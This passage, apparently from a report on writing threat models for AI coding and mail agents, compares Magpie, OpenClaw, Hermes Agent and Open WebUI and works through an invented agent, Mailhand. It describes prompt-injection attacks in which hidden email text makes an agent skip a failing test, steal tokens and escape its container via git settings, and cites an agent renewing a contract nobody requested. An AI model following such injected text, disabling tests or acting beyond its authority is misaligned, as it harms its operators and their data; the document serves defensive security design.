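The developers narrowed the disclaimer to exclude the policy file, which now falls under a promise, C-E3. For write operations, `vetted-ops` accepts only a policy that is byte-for-byte identical to a copy the user placed in a folder the sandbox can't write to. A steered agent therefore gains nothing for those operations by altering the version in the project folder. The developers state that the protection is weaker if an operator keeps the policy inside the repository, because the harness stops its own editing tools from changing the file, but a shell command can still change it.

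The other two exclusions had similar faults. The draft listed tools for developing Magpie as unsupported, although the project had fixed a sandbox problem in one of them. Its disclaimer about unreliable rules for shell commands also covered rules for the harness's file tools, which do work.

After these corrections, no report of a problem the project had fixed would be dismissed. The developers repeated the test for the November version and got the same result. They now block any change to the threat model that would cause such a report to be dismissed.

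Such a test can't show that the rules will handle new reports well, because the developers adjusted the draft until it gave the right answers for these items, then tested it on the same items. They also wrote five new promises to cover past problems that matched no existing promise. These changes made agreement close to certain. A fairer test would hold back some items until the wording was final, or use reports from another project.

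The test also relies on the project's past decisions being correct, so if the developers once dismissed a real vulnerability, the draft could repeat the mistake and still pass. Nearly all the listed items were real problems, so the test shows little about how well the procedure rejects bad reports, which is a large part of its purpose. Reviewers later found two more overly broad exclusions that none of the past items had exposed.

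At least one conflict of this kind seems to remain. Some operators install Magpie from a git tag, a version label that the repository's owner can move to different code. C-D3 promises that installation stops if the tag has moved. For Magpie itself, however, no code enforces this. Instead, a skill instructs the model to check whether the tag has moved, and the first disclaimer says that Magpie does not guarantee that the model follows a skill. If the model skipped the check and installed the altered code, someone applying the rules literally would close the report at step 7, before reaching the promise at step 8. The developers would presumably not want that outcome. They could avoid it by moving the check into code or by making an exception for it in the disclaimer.

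### The operator as the last check

Apache Magpie's overview page sums up the design: "The agent proposes. The human decides." Magpie drafts emails but never sends them, and it changes a tracker or repository only after the operator confirms. According to the threat model, the operator is the final defence against subtle errors by the agent. The document assumes that the operator is competent and acts in good faith, and warns that a maintainer who approves everything has in effect switched to the fully autonomous mode that the developers deliberately left out.

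C-G1, the promise behind this design, is only that Ana will be asked for approval. Suppose a hostile bug report causes her agent to add one line that weakens a login check while it prepares a genuine fix. Ana sees a long list of mostly correct changes and approves them. C-G1 held, because the prompt appeared and waited for her answer. The failure lies in an operator assumption, which no update to Magpie will fix.

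The developers don't estimate how often operators miss something harmful. The formula for repeated injection attempts can also give a rough estimate of the risk over repeated approvals. If Ana has a 1% chance of missing each harmful request and her errors are independent, she has about a 63% chance of missing at least one in 100 such requests (1 − 0.99^100).

| Chance of missing one harmful request | At least one miss in 10 | At least one miss in 100 |
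|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% |

These rates are illustrative, and Ana's errors, like attacks on a model, are probably not independent. A disguise that fools her once will probably fool her again, which makes it less likely that she misses anything at all but leaves the average number of misses the same. Her attention will also vary, because harmful requests arrive among many harmless ones, and after approving a long run of good proposals she has some reason to read the next one less closely.

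Measuring the missing rate would require planting harmful proposals among real ones and seeing how many the operators approve. Their overall approval rate is not enough, because an operator who approves nearly everything may be careless, or her agent may nearly always propose something sensible. The test would fit naturally into the quarterly exercise the developers have committed to, in which testers play the attackers, but the developers list among their accepted gaps that the exercise has no schedule yet.

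Magpie's other controls leave fewer decisions that depend on Ana's attention. In triage mode, which the developers recommend for unattended work, the agent only reads from the public repository. The developers also run one of their own development tools with approval prompts off, but they require a sandbox enforced by the operating system and no credentials for uploading code. An operator who finds herself approving actions without reading them could follow the same rule and remove the agent's ability to do harm before she stops checking what it does.

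### Length, upkeep and the secure setup

To find out whether her token is safe, Ana has to read a promise in one table, the settings that affect it in another, the disclaimers in a third and perhaps an appendix of 36 numbered countermeasures. The document is more useful to somebody classifying reports than to somebody installing the software. The Apache Software Foundation's guidance for its projects suggests plainer questions that a small project could answer on a single page, such as whether logs may contain credentials and whether the project or the operator should prevent password guessing.

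A document this detailed also goes out of date quickly. Apache Steward's *Security threat model*, an earlier version under the project's former name, covers eight security skills and describes an automatic check of the sandbox settings as planned. The current appendix covers fifteen skills, and the check now exists. The number of promises rose from 31 to 36 between 27 October and 5 November. The developers must revisit the text whenever they add a skill family, a tool or a way to install Magpie, and whenever a component changes what it runs outside the sandbox.

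Most of the promises also assume the secure setup, which combines a sandbox, permission rules and an environment free of secrets. *RFC-AI-0002* (Potiuk, 2026) proposes this setup as an opt-in for projects that handle sensitive material. Without it, the agent can read and write whatever the operator's account can. The developers require it for the security skills and only recommend it for the rest, but only two of the 36 rows in the table of promises list it as a condition. Ana, who uses Magpie for ordinary bug reports, could see no mention of the setup beside a promise and wrongly conclude that the promise applies to her.

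Ana faces a similar problem when she chooses which version to install. The threat model describes the development code, version 0.9.0.dev, but the last release is 0.1.0. She is advised to prefer the signed release, which the threat model does not cover, while the current code from the marketplace is unsigned. Apache APISIX's maintainers deal with the mismatch between model and release by judging a report against the model as it stood for the release in question. Magpie's developers could do the same by publishing a threat model with each release and listing the promises not yet implemented in it.

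## What a complete document contains, with one agent worked through

The table compares the current documents of the four larger projects. For Hermes Agent it uses the rewritten policy.

| | OpenClaw | Hermes Agent | Open WebUI | Magpie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted parties | One operator, or a team whose members trust each other | The operator, and every approved caller equally | Administrators; other users only within their permissions | The operator, reviewed configuration, and third-party skills at a fixed version |
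| Boundary relied on | Gateway login, with a separate gateway for each group that shares trust | The operating system | Sign-in and permissions for each user | The harness's sandbox, checks outside it, and the operator's confirmation |
| Prompt injection | Not a vulnerability unless it gets past a policy, login or sandbox check | Not a vulnerability without a further breach, such as a sandbox escape | Not a vulnerability unless it exploits a flaw in the software | An expected attack; a report counts if it breaks a numbered promise |
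| Commands by default | On the host, without approval | On the host, with a check for commands that look dangerous | None on the server until an administrator sets this up | Through the harness; changes wait for confirmation |
| Limitations | Findings the maintainers close, and a threat catalogue | Checks that are not boundaries, and excluded reports | Five accepted risks, with reasons | 17 numbered disclaimers, and open questions |
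| Version | None on the trust-model page | None for the policy itself | The main branch only | One commit of the development code |

Much of this follows from each project's purpose. Open WebUI gives accounts to people who may not trust each other, so its maintainers have to isolate users from one another. OpenClaw is a personal assistant with no users to separate, and its maintainers tell anyone who hosts several organisations to run an isolated gateway for each. Magpie runs inside a third-party harness, so its developers configure that harness's sandbox and leave defects in it to the vendor. The four projects' policies on prompt injection differ mostly in wording. The maintainers of all four count a report as a vulnerability only if something besides the model's judgement fails.

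The documents' different purposes don't explain why they lack version numbers. An operator who installed OpenClaw in the spring can't tell which parts of the trust-model page apply to her copy. Nous Research asks people who report security issues which version of Hermes they tested, but it doesn't give a version number for the policy they are supposed to apply.

The four projects also don't list in one place what each credential permits, how long it lasts and how to cancel it. Apache Magpie's developers come closest, with a list of the tokens for GitHub, mail and the CVE tool, the attackers likely to want each one and the control that protects it. But they leave the choice of permissions to the operator.

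### The parts, and the decision each one supports

Each part of a threat model should help somebody decide something. The developers can leave out any part that wouldn't change what a reader does.

| Part | What it contains | Decision it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Version and scope | The releases and components the developers have analysed | Whether the document applies to this installation |
| Assets and credentials | What an attacker might want, and what each key or token permits | What to keep away from the agent, and what to cancel first after a break-in |
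| Principals | Everyone who can give instructions or hold data, and how far the developers trust them | Whom to give access |
| Inputs | Each route by which text reaches the model, and who can write to it | Which sources to connect |
| Boundaries | Where trust changes, and what enforces the separation | Which separations to rely on |
| Adversaries | The attackers the developers plan for or exclude, and the model's own errors | Whether the developers had this operator's situation in mind |
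| Claims | Promises, with their conditions and the sign of a failure | Whether an incident is a vulnerability |
| Disclaimers | Protections the project does not provide | What the operator has to add |
| Operator assumptions | Conditions the claims depend on | Whether this setup qualifies for the claims |
| Limitations | Known weaknesses of this version | Whether to install, restrict or wait |
| Revision triggers | Changes after which the developers must reread the document | When to stop relying on an old copy |

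A security warning can fail to reach administrators if its database entry doesn't list the affected versions. On 27 and 28 September 2026, Open WebUI's maintainers published 19 advisories while GitHub was still processing their requests for CVE identifiers. VulnCheck, another organisation that may assign identifiers, issued its own records for all 19 on 12 October, and GitHub then declined the requests as duplicates. According to Open WebUI, the resulting entries in GitHub's database lack the package name and the affected versions. GitHub's alert service matches on those fields, so it has never alerted administrators to any of the 19. This is one side's account of a dispute.

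The list of adversaries should include the model's own errors, because controls aimed only at hostile text will miss them. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an invoice-processing agent that notices a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that the invoices keep moving. Nobody has attacked the agent, and the supplier and the amount may both be within its limits, but the renewal would commit the company to a contract that nobody asked for.

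Nous Research offers Hermes's deny rules only as protection against mistakes. An operator can match such controls to threats only if the list of threats includes both mistakes and attacks.

Claims should describe the software as it is today. Magpie's developers want any tool that applies patches to refuse a patch that differs from the one somebody reviewed. The two tools this would apply to still exist only as documentation, so the developers record it as a design requirement, separate from their promises, and nobody may use it to settle a report.

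Magpie's revision triggers include changes to the harness settings and any case in which the developers closed a report based on an unconfirmed claim. Operators have other triggers, such as a new mailbox, token or plugin, that the developers will never hear about. The developers know how the sandbox works and what they promise, but only the operator knows which repositories her token can change. A practical document therefore has blank rows for the operator to fill in, next to the developers' entries.

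### Attacks in scope, out of scope and left over

Internet engineers had the same difficulty with the word "scope" decades ago. They publish their standards in a series called RFCs, and every RFC must have a security section. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003) explains how to write one, because these sections had historically been weak.

Authors must state which attacks are out of scope and why. For the attacks in scope, they must state which ones the protocol protects against and which it remains vulnerable to. They should also describe the risk that remains for users and operators after everyone has deployed the protections, for instance from a faulty implementation or the failure of a related protocol.

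Agent projects' threat models often omit attacks that are in scope but that the software remains vulnerable to. OpenClaw's exclusion of prompt injection in February is an example. Under Rescorla and Korver's scheme, prompt injection would be in scope as an attack the software is vulnerable to, while an attacker who already controls the host would be out of scope. The two call for different responses because an operator can restrict what an agent can reach if prompt injection steers it, but can't expect an agent platform to protect her from someone who controls the machine.

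In the older standard, Rescorla and Korver normally assume that the attacker controls the network and that the computers at both ends are sound. That assumption doesn't carry over to agents, because the network may be safe while the program at one end follows instructions from a stranger's email.

### What to record about an assumption

An assumption needs five fields: the condition, the reason for it, a way to check it, what fails if it is false, and whether software enforces it.

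One assumption behind Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, a set of programs that check an agent's actions against policies, suits this format. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* warns that an operator can import the toolkit, load no policies, and wrongly believe that the agent is under control. The condition is that the operator has loaded policies and chosen strict mode. The reason is that the toolkit allows every action if it has no policy. Operators can check the condition by running `agt doctor` and `agt audit`. If the condition is false, the agent runs without any rules. Software enforces the condition only in part, because strict mode blocks tools that no rule mentions, but the operator has to select it.

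An operator who knows the reason can judge setups the developers didn't foresee. The check should produce a result she can see, such as an attempt to read a dummy file from inside the sandbox, which either fails or prints the file. An instruction like "Make sure the sandbox is working" is too vague to act on. She learns from the last field whether she has to repeat the check after every change or can leave it to the software.

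### What to record about a credential

For each credential, the document should give its holder, scope, lifetime and revocation route, and whether the model or its commands can read it.

The holder matters because a service treats each request as coming from whoever is named on the token. If an agent uses its owner's account, someone reading the service's logs can't tell her actions from the agent's. OpenAI recommends giving agents their own identities, with short-lived credentials for specific tasks.

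The document has to say how to revoke a stolen session token, because operators can easily get this wrong. Unless an Open WebUI installation has Redis, a separate data store, signing out doesn't cancel the token, and a thief who has it stays signed in. By default, the token remains valid for up to four weeks. Changing the password ends every session.

Agents also accumulate credentials from one task to the next. Microsoft lists this as a remaining risk, since its toolkit neither observes nor revokes the credentials an agent keeps. An agent that needed a database password in the morning may still have it in the afternoon, when it is reading an untrusted web page.

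The last field has to cover the model and its commands separately, because a token that never appears in the text the model reads may still be available to any command the model runs. Tracecat, a platform for automated workflows and agents, attaches most credentials outside the agent's sandbox. Its developers name two exceptions that enter the shared sandbox, the credentials for locally run MCP servers and the login that the agent's runtime uses for its database. This tells operators which credentials to treat as readable.

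### Why hiding a token does not prevent its misuse

A credential proxy keeps a token out of the agent's environment. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* recommends the following arrangement.

1. The agent sends a request without a token.
2. A proxy outside the agent's sandbox receives the request and can check the destination against a list.
3. The proxy adds the token and forwards the request.
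4. The service answers, and the agent sees only the answer.

This is harder with HTTPS, which most services use, because an ordinary proxy only relays the encrypted traffic and can't insert anything into it. The operator can install the proxy's certificate inside the sandbox so that the proxy can decrypt the traffic, or she can give the agent a tool that makes the authenticated request from outside. Some software also ignores proxy settings, as the `fetch` function in Node.js does by default. If the container has no network of its own, these direct connections fail.

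The proxy protects the token, but the agent can still do whatever the token permits. Ana's agent, for example, could upload false prices from inside OpenShell. The proxy adds the token to any request for an approved address, even if someone has steered the agent. OpenAI notes more generally that a valid credential gives access to a system but does not show which actions anyone authorised.

A proxy still limits how long the damage can last. An attacker who copies a token can use it from anywhere until it expires or someone revokes it, while an attacker who can only steer the agent loses access when the operator stops the agent. The proxy's log also helps her find out what happened. If the proxy decrypts traffic, it can refuse some requests, such as a push to the wrong repository, but that protection comes from filtering requests rather than from keeping the token secret.

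Anthropic also warns operators about broad credentials for an approved domain, because the agent could use them to send data out. Magpie's `egress-gateway` has the same gap with GitHub.

### The main entries for an invented agent

Mailhand is an invented agent platform. Lena, who maintains twelve code repositories with a colleague, runs it on a rented server. Mailhand reads her mailbox, picks out bug reports and patches, edits the code, runs the tests in a shell, and pushes the result to a new branch. Its GitHub token gives it write access to all twelve repositories, nine public and three private.

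Shell commands run in a container that holds copies of the repositories. Mailhand's mail reader runs outside the container, under its own account on the server. Lena's setup would be unsupported under Hermes's policy, because the agent takes in email from strangers and only part of the agent runs in a sandbox. Mailhand's developers do support the setup, so they have to say exactly what the container does.

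| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version and scope | Mailhand 2.3 on Linux: the mail reader, the shell container and the git support. We have not analysed plugins. |
| Assets | Private mail, including unpublished vulnerability reports; the code in twelve repositories; any secrets their automated builds use |
| Principals | Lena gives instructions. People who send mail or contribute code do not. We do not rely on the model's judgement. The model provider sees the mail that the model processes. |
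| Inputs | Mail and attachments, from anyone; code and comments, from contributors; command output, from anyone whose code the tests run; Mailhand's own notes, which may repeat any of these |
| Boundaries | Between mail and the model, nothing enforces a separation. Between commands and the server, the container does. Between Mailhand and GitHub, the token's permissions and the branch rules do. |
| Adversaries | A stranger who sends mail; a malicious contributor or software package; the model itself, when it makes a mistake. We exclude anyone with root access to the server. |
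| Claims | M1: commands the agent starts cannot read the server's files outside the shared folder. M2: Mailhand cannot send mail. |
| Disclaimers | We do not stop mail from steering the model. We do not restrict what a command does with the GitHub token. |
| Limitations | Git uses the token inside the container, so every command there can read it. Give the token few repositories and a short life. |
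| Revision triggers | A new input or credential; a change in what runs outside the container; a report that no entry covers |

The developers can't promise that Mailhand will ask Lena before every push, because any command in the container can read the token and run git directly. A prompt in Mailhand's push function would be a guardrail, and calling it a claim would mislead Lena about the action she most wants to control.

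Three assumptions support the claims and protect the repositories:

| Condition | Reason | Check | If it is false | Enforced by software? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The main branch of each repository accepts only changes that a second person has approved | Commands can push without asking | Push a harmless commit to the main branch with Mailhand's token; GitHub should refuse it | A steered agent can put code straight into the next release | By GitHub, once Lena has set the rule |
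| The container shares only the repository folder | M1 depends on it | Put a dummy file elsewhere on the server and try to print it from the container | Commands can read whatever else Lena has shared | In part: Mailhand refuses to share a home folder, but can't recognise every sensitive one |
| Mailhand's access to the mailbox is read-only | M2 depends on it | Look up Mailhand's permissions in the mail account's settings | A steered agent can write to anyone in Lena's name | Yes: Mailhand refuses wider access |

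Lena has to make the test push with Mailhand's token. A branch rule can exempt administrators, and the token authenticates as Lena, so a rule that looks right on the settings page may not apply to her agent.

| Credential | Holder | Scope | Lifetime | How to revoke it | Can the model or its commands read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub token | Mailhand, acting as Lena | Read and write code in twelve repositories | 90 days | Delete it in Lena's GitHub settings | Commands can; the model can if a command prints it |
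| Mailbox token | The mail reader, acting as Lena | Read every message | Until revoked | Remove Mailhand from the mail account's connected applications | No, but the model reads the messages |
| Model provider's key | A proxy on the server | Requests up to a monthly spending limit | Until revoked | Delete it in the provider's console | No; the proxy adds it |

"Read every message" can expose Lena's accounts on other websites, because many sites send password-reset links by email. An attacker could request a reset link for one of those accounts, then steer Mailhand into passing it on.

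OpenAI suggests identifying an agent's "maximum completed effect", the most consequential thing it can finish before it needs another independent decision. With the branch rules in place, code needs a second person's approval to reach a main branch. But Mailhand can push to a new branch without approval, and nine of the repositories are public. The worst thing it can finish on its own may therefore be to publish Lena's private mail, including an unpublished vulnerability report, by writing it into a file and pushing it. Lena could delete the branch, but she couldn't know who had already copied the mail.

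### From twelve repositories to one

Suppose Lena replaces the token with one that can write only to `parser`, a public repository that receives most of the patches, and changes nothing else.

| Possible loss | Token for twelve repositories | Token for `parser` only |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful or mistaken changes on branches | Any of the twelve | `parser` |
| Theft of private code | All three private repositories | None through the token, but the old copies in the container remain readable until Lena deletes them |
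| Theft of secrets from automated builds | Any repository where a new branch starts a build that uses secrets | `parser`, if its builds work this way |
| Publication of private mail | The whole mailbox | The whole mailbox |
| Takeover of other accounts through reset links | Any account that relies on the mailbox alone | The same |
| Money spent on the model | Up to the monthly limit | The same |

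A few minutes' work considerably reduces the first three losses. It does not change the chance that a message steers the model, because the token does not affect what the model reads.

The number of repositories is also only a rough guide to the damage. If the other eleven projects automatically install the latest release of `parser`, an attacker who gets bad code past the reviewer reaches them all without access to their repositories. Lena would do better to choose the repository that the fewest other projects depend on, if Mailhand is still useful there.

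To protect her mail, she has to change what Mailhand can read or where it can write. She could create a separate address for public bug reports and connect only that one. Private messages and reset links would then never reach the model, but she would have to forward some reports by hand.

Restricting where Mailhand writes is harder. Lena could have it push only to a private repository, but a malicious message can include a token for the attacker's own GitHub account. A steered agent could use that token to upload her mail to the attacker's account, over the GitHub connection that the container needs anyway. The separate address is the better remedy because it gives the agent no access to her private mail.

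### Testing the entries with an incident report

OpenAI's guide describes a coding agent that reads an instruction in a repository to install an unapproved package and disable a security test. An invented incident along the same lines can test Mailhand's document. Lena has already narrowed the token but still has her whole mailbox connected. She sends the developers this report:

1. A message with a patch for `parser` contained hidden text that told the agent to install a package and skip a failing test. Mailhand did both.
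2. The package read the GitHub token and pushed a branch to `parser`. GitHub refused its attempts to change the main branch and to write to another repository.
3. The package changed the git settings in the shared folder, so that git would start another program whenever it looked for changed files.
4. Mailhand then ran git on that folder from outside the container, to prepare a summary for Lena. Git started the program, which ran under Mailhand's account on the server, read the mailbox token and sent it to the attacker.

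The document settles the first three events quickly. The developers disclaimed steering by mail. They listed the GitHub token's exposure as a limitation, so Lena knew about it and can see where to delete the token. GitHub's two refusals show that the branch rule worked and that the narrower token protected the other eleven repositories.

The fourth event reveals a fault in M1. The developers promised that "commands the agent starts" can't read the server's other files, but here Mailhand itself started git. A maintainer who applied the wording literally could reject the report, even though a stranger's email had led to the theft of the whole mailbox. The credential table was also wrong. It listed the mailbox token as unavailable to commands, but the package obtained it indirectly.

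The developers should accept the report and fix both the software and the text. Mailhand can run git inside the container, where the altered settings do less harm. In a better M1, the developers would promise that code supplied by the agent, a package or a repository runs only inside the container. Magpie's C-E6 has a similar form and lists the places outside code may come from.

Lena can also tell from the report what to do first. She should remove Mailhand from her mail account's connected applications, because the attacker can keep reading new messages until she does. Then she should delete the GitHub token and check the mailbox for reset links she didn't request. Narrowing the GitHub token's permissions had made no difference to this loss.

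An invented incident can reveal only the faults its inventor thinks of. A project that has past reports should use them, as Magpie's developers did, and add incidents from similar platforms. The git trick above resembles the flaw in Hermes Agent 0.18.2, so a new project could have tested its wording against that flaw before publishing.

### What European law will require

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), which Kohnfelder and Shostack cite in arguing for publishing threat models, covers software and devices supplied on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity. Its second annex, *Information and instructions to the user*, lists what must accompany each product.

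Manufacturers must describe any known or foreseeable circumstance, in intended use or "reasonably foreseeable misuse", that may lead to significant cybersecurity risks. They must identify the product, state its intended purpose and security properties, and say when support ends. They must also explain what users must do to run it securely, from installation to the removal of their data. These duties closely match the entries for version and scope, claims, limitations and operator assumptions.

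The reference to misuse could matter a great deal for agent platforms. Scanners have found tens of thousands of OpenClaw panels on the internet, so a company selling a similar product could hardly argue that such exposure was unforeseeable. Telling users to keep the panel private might not be enough unless the company also explained what could happen if it were exposed.

The Act entered into force on 10 December 2024, but its duties begin in stages. Under the text adopted in 2024, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026. The duty to inform users and most other requirements apply from 11 December 2027.

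Open-source software falls under the manufacturers' duties only if its maker supplies it commercially. Publishing code without making money from it doesn't count as commercial, and people who only contribute to somebody else's project don't take on the manufacturer's duties. Supplying free software can still be commercial, for example if the maker sells technical support for more than it costs to provide, or uses the software to earn money from other services. Developers who sell a hosted version of a free agent platform may therefore need legal advice.

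The Act has lighter rules for "open-source software stewards", which are organisations, other than manufacturers, that give sustained support to particular open-source products intended for commercial use. A foundation that looks after widely used software may well qualify. Stewards must document a cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and proper handling of vulnerabilities, and must cooperate with the authorities. They also have some reporting duties, depending on their role in development. They don't have to supply the information in the annex, and authorities can't fine them for breaking the Act.

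A volunteer who publishes something like Mailhand without earning money from it would thus have no obligations to users under this law, while a company that sells a product containing the same code would have to give them the full information. The company would also have to exercise due diligence over third-party components, which would require knowing what runs outside the container and who can read the token.
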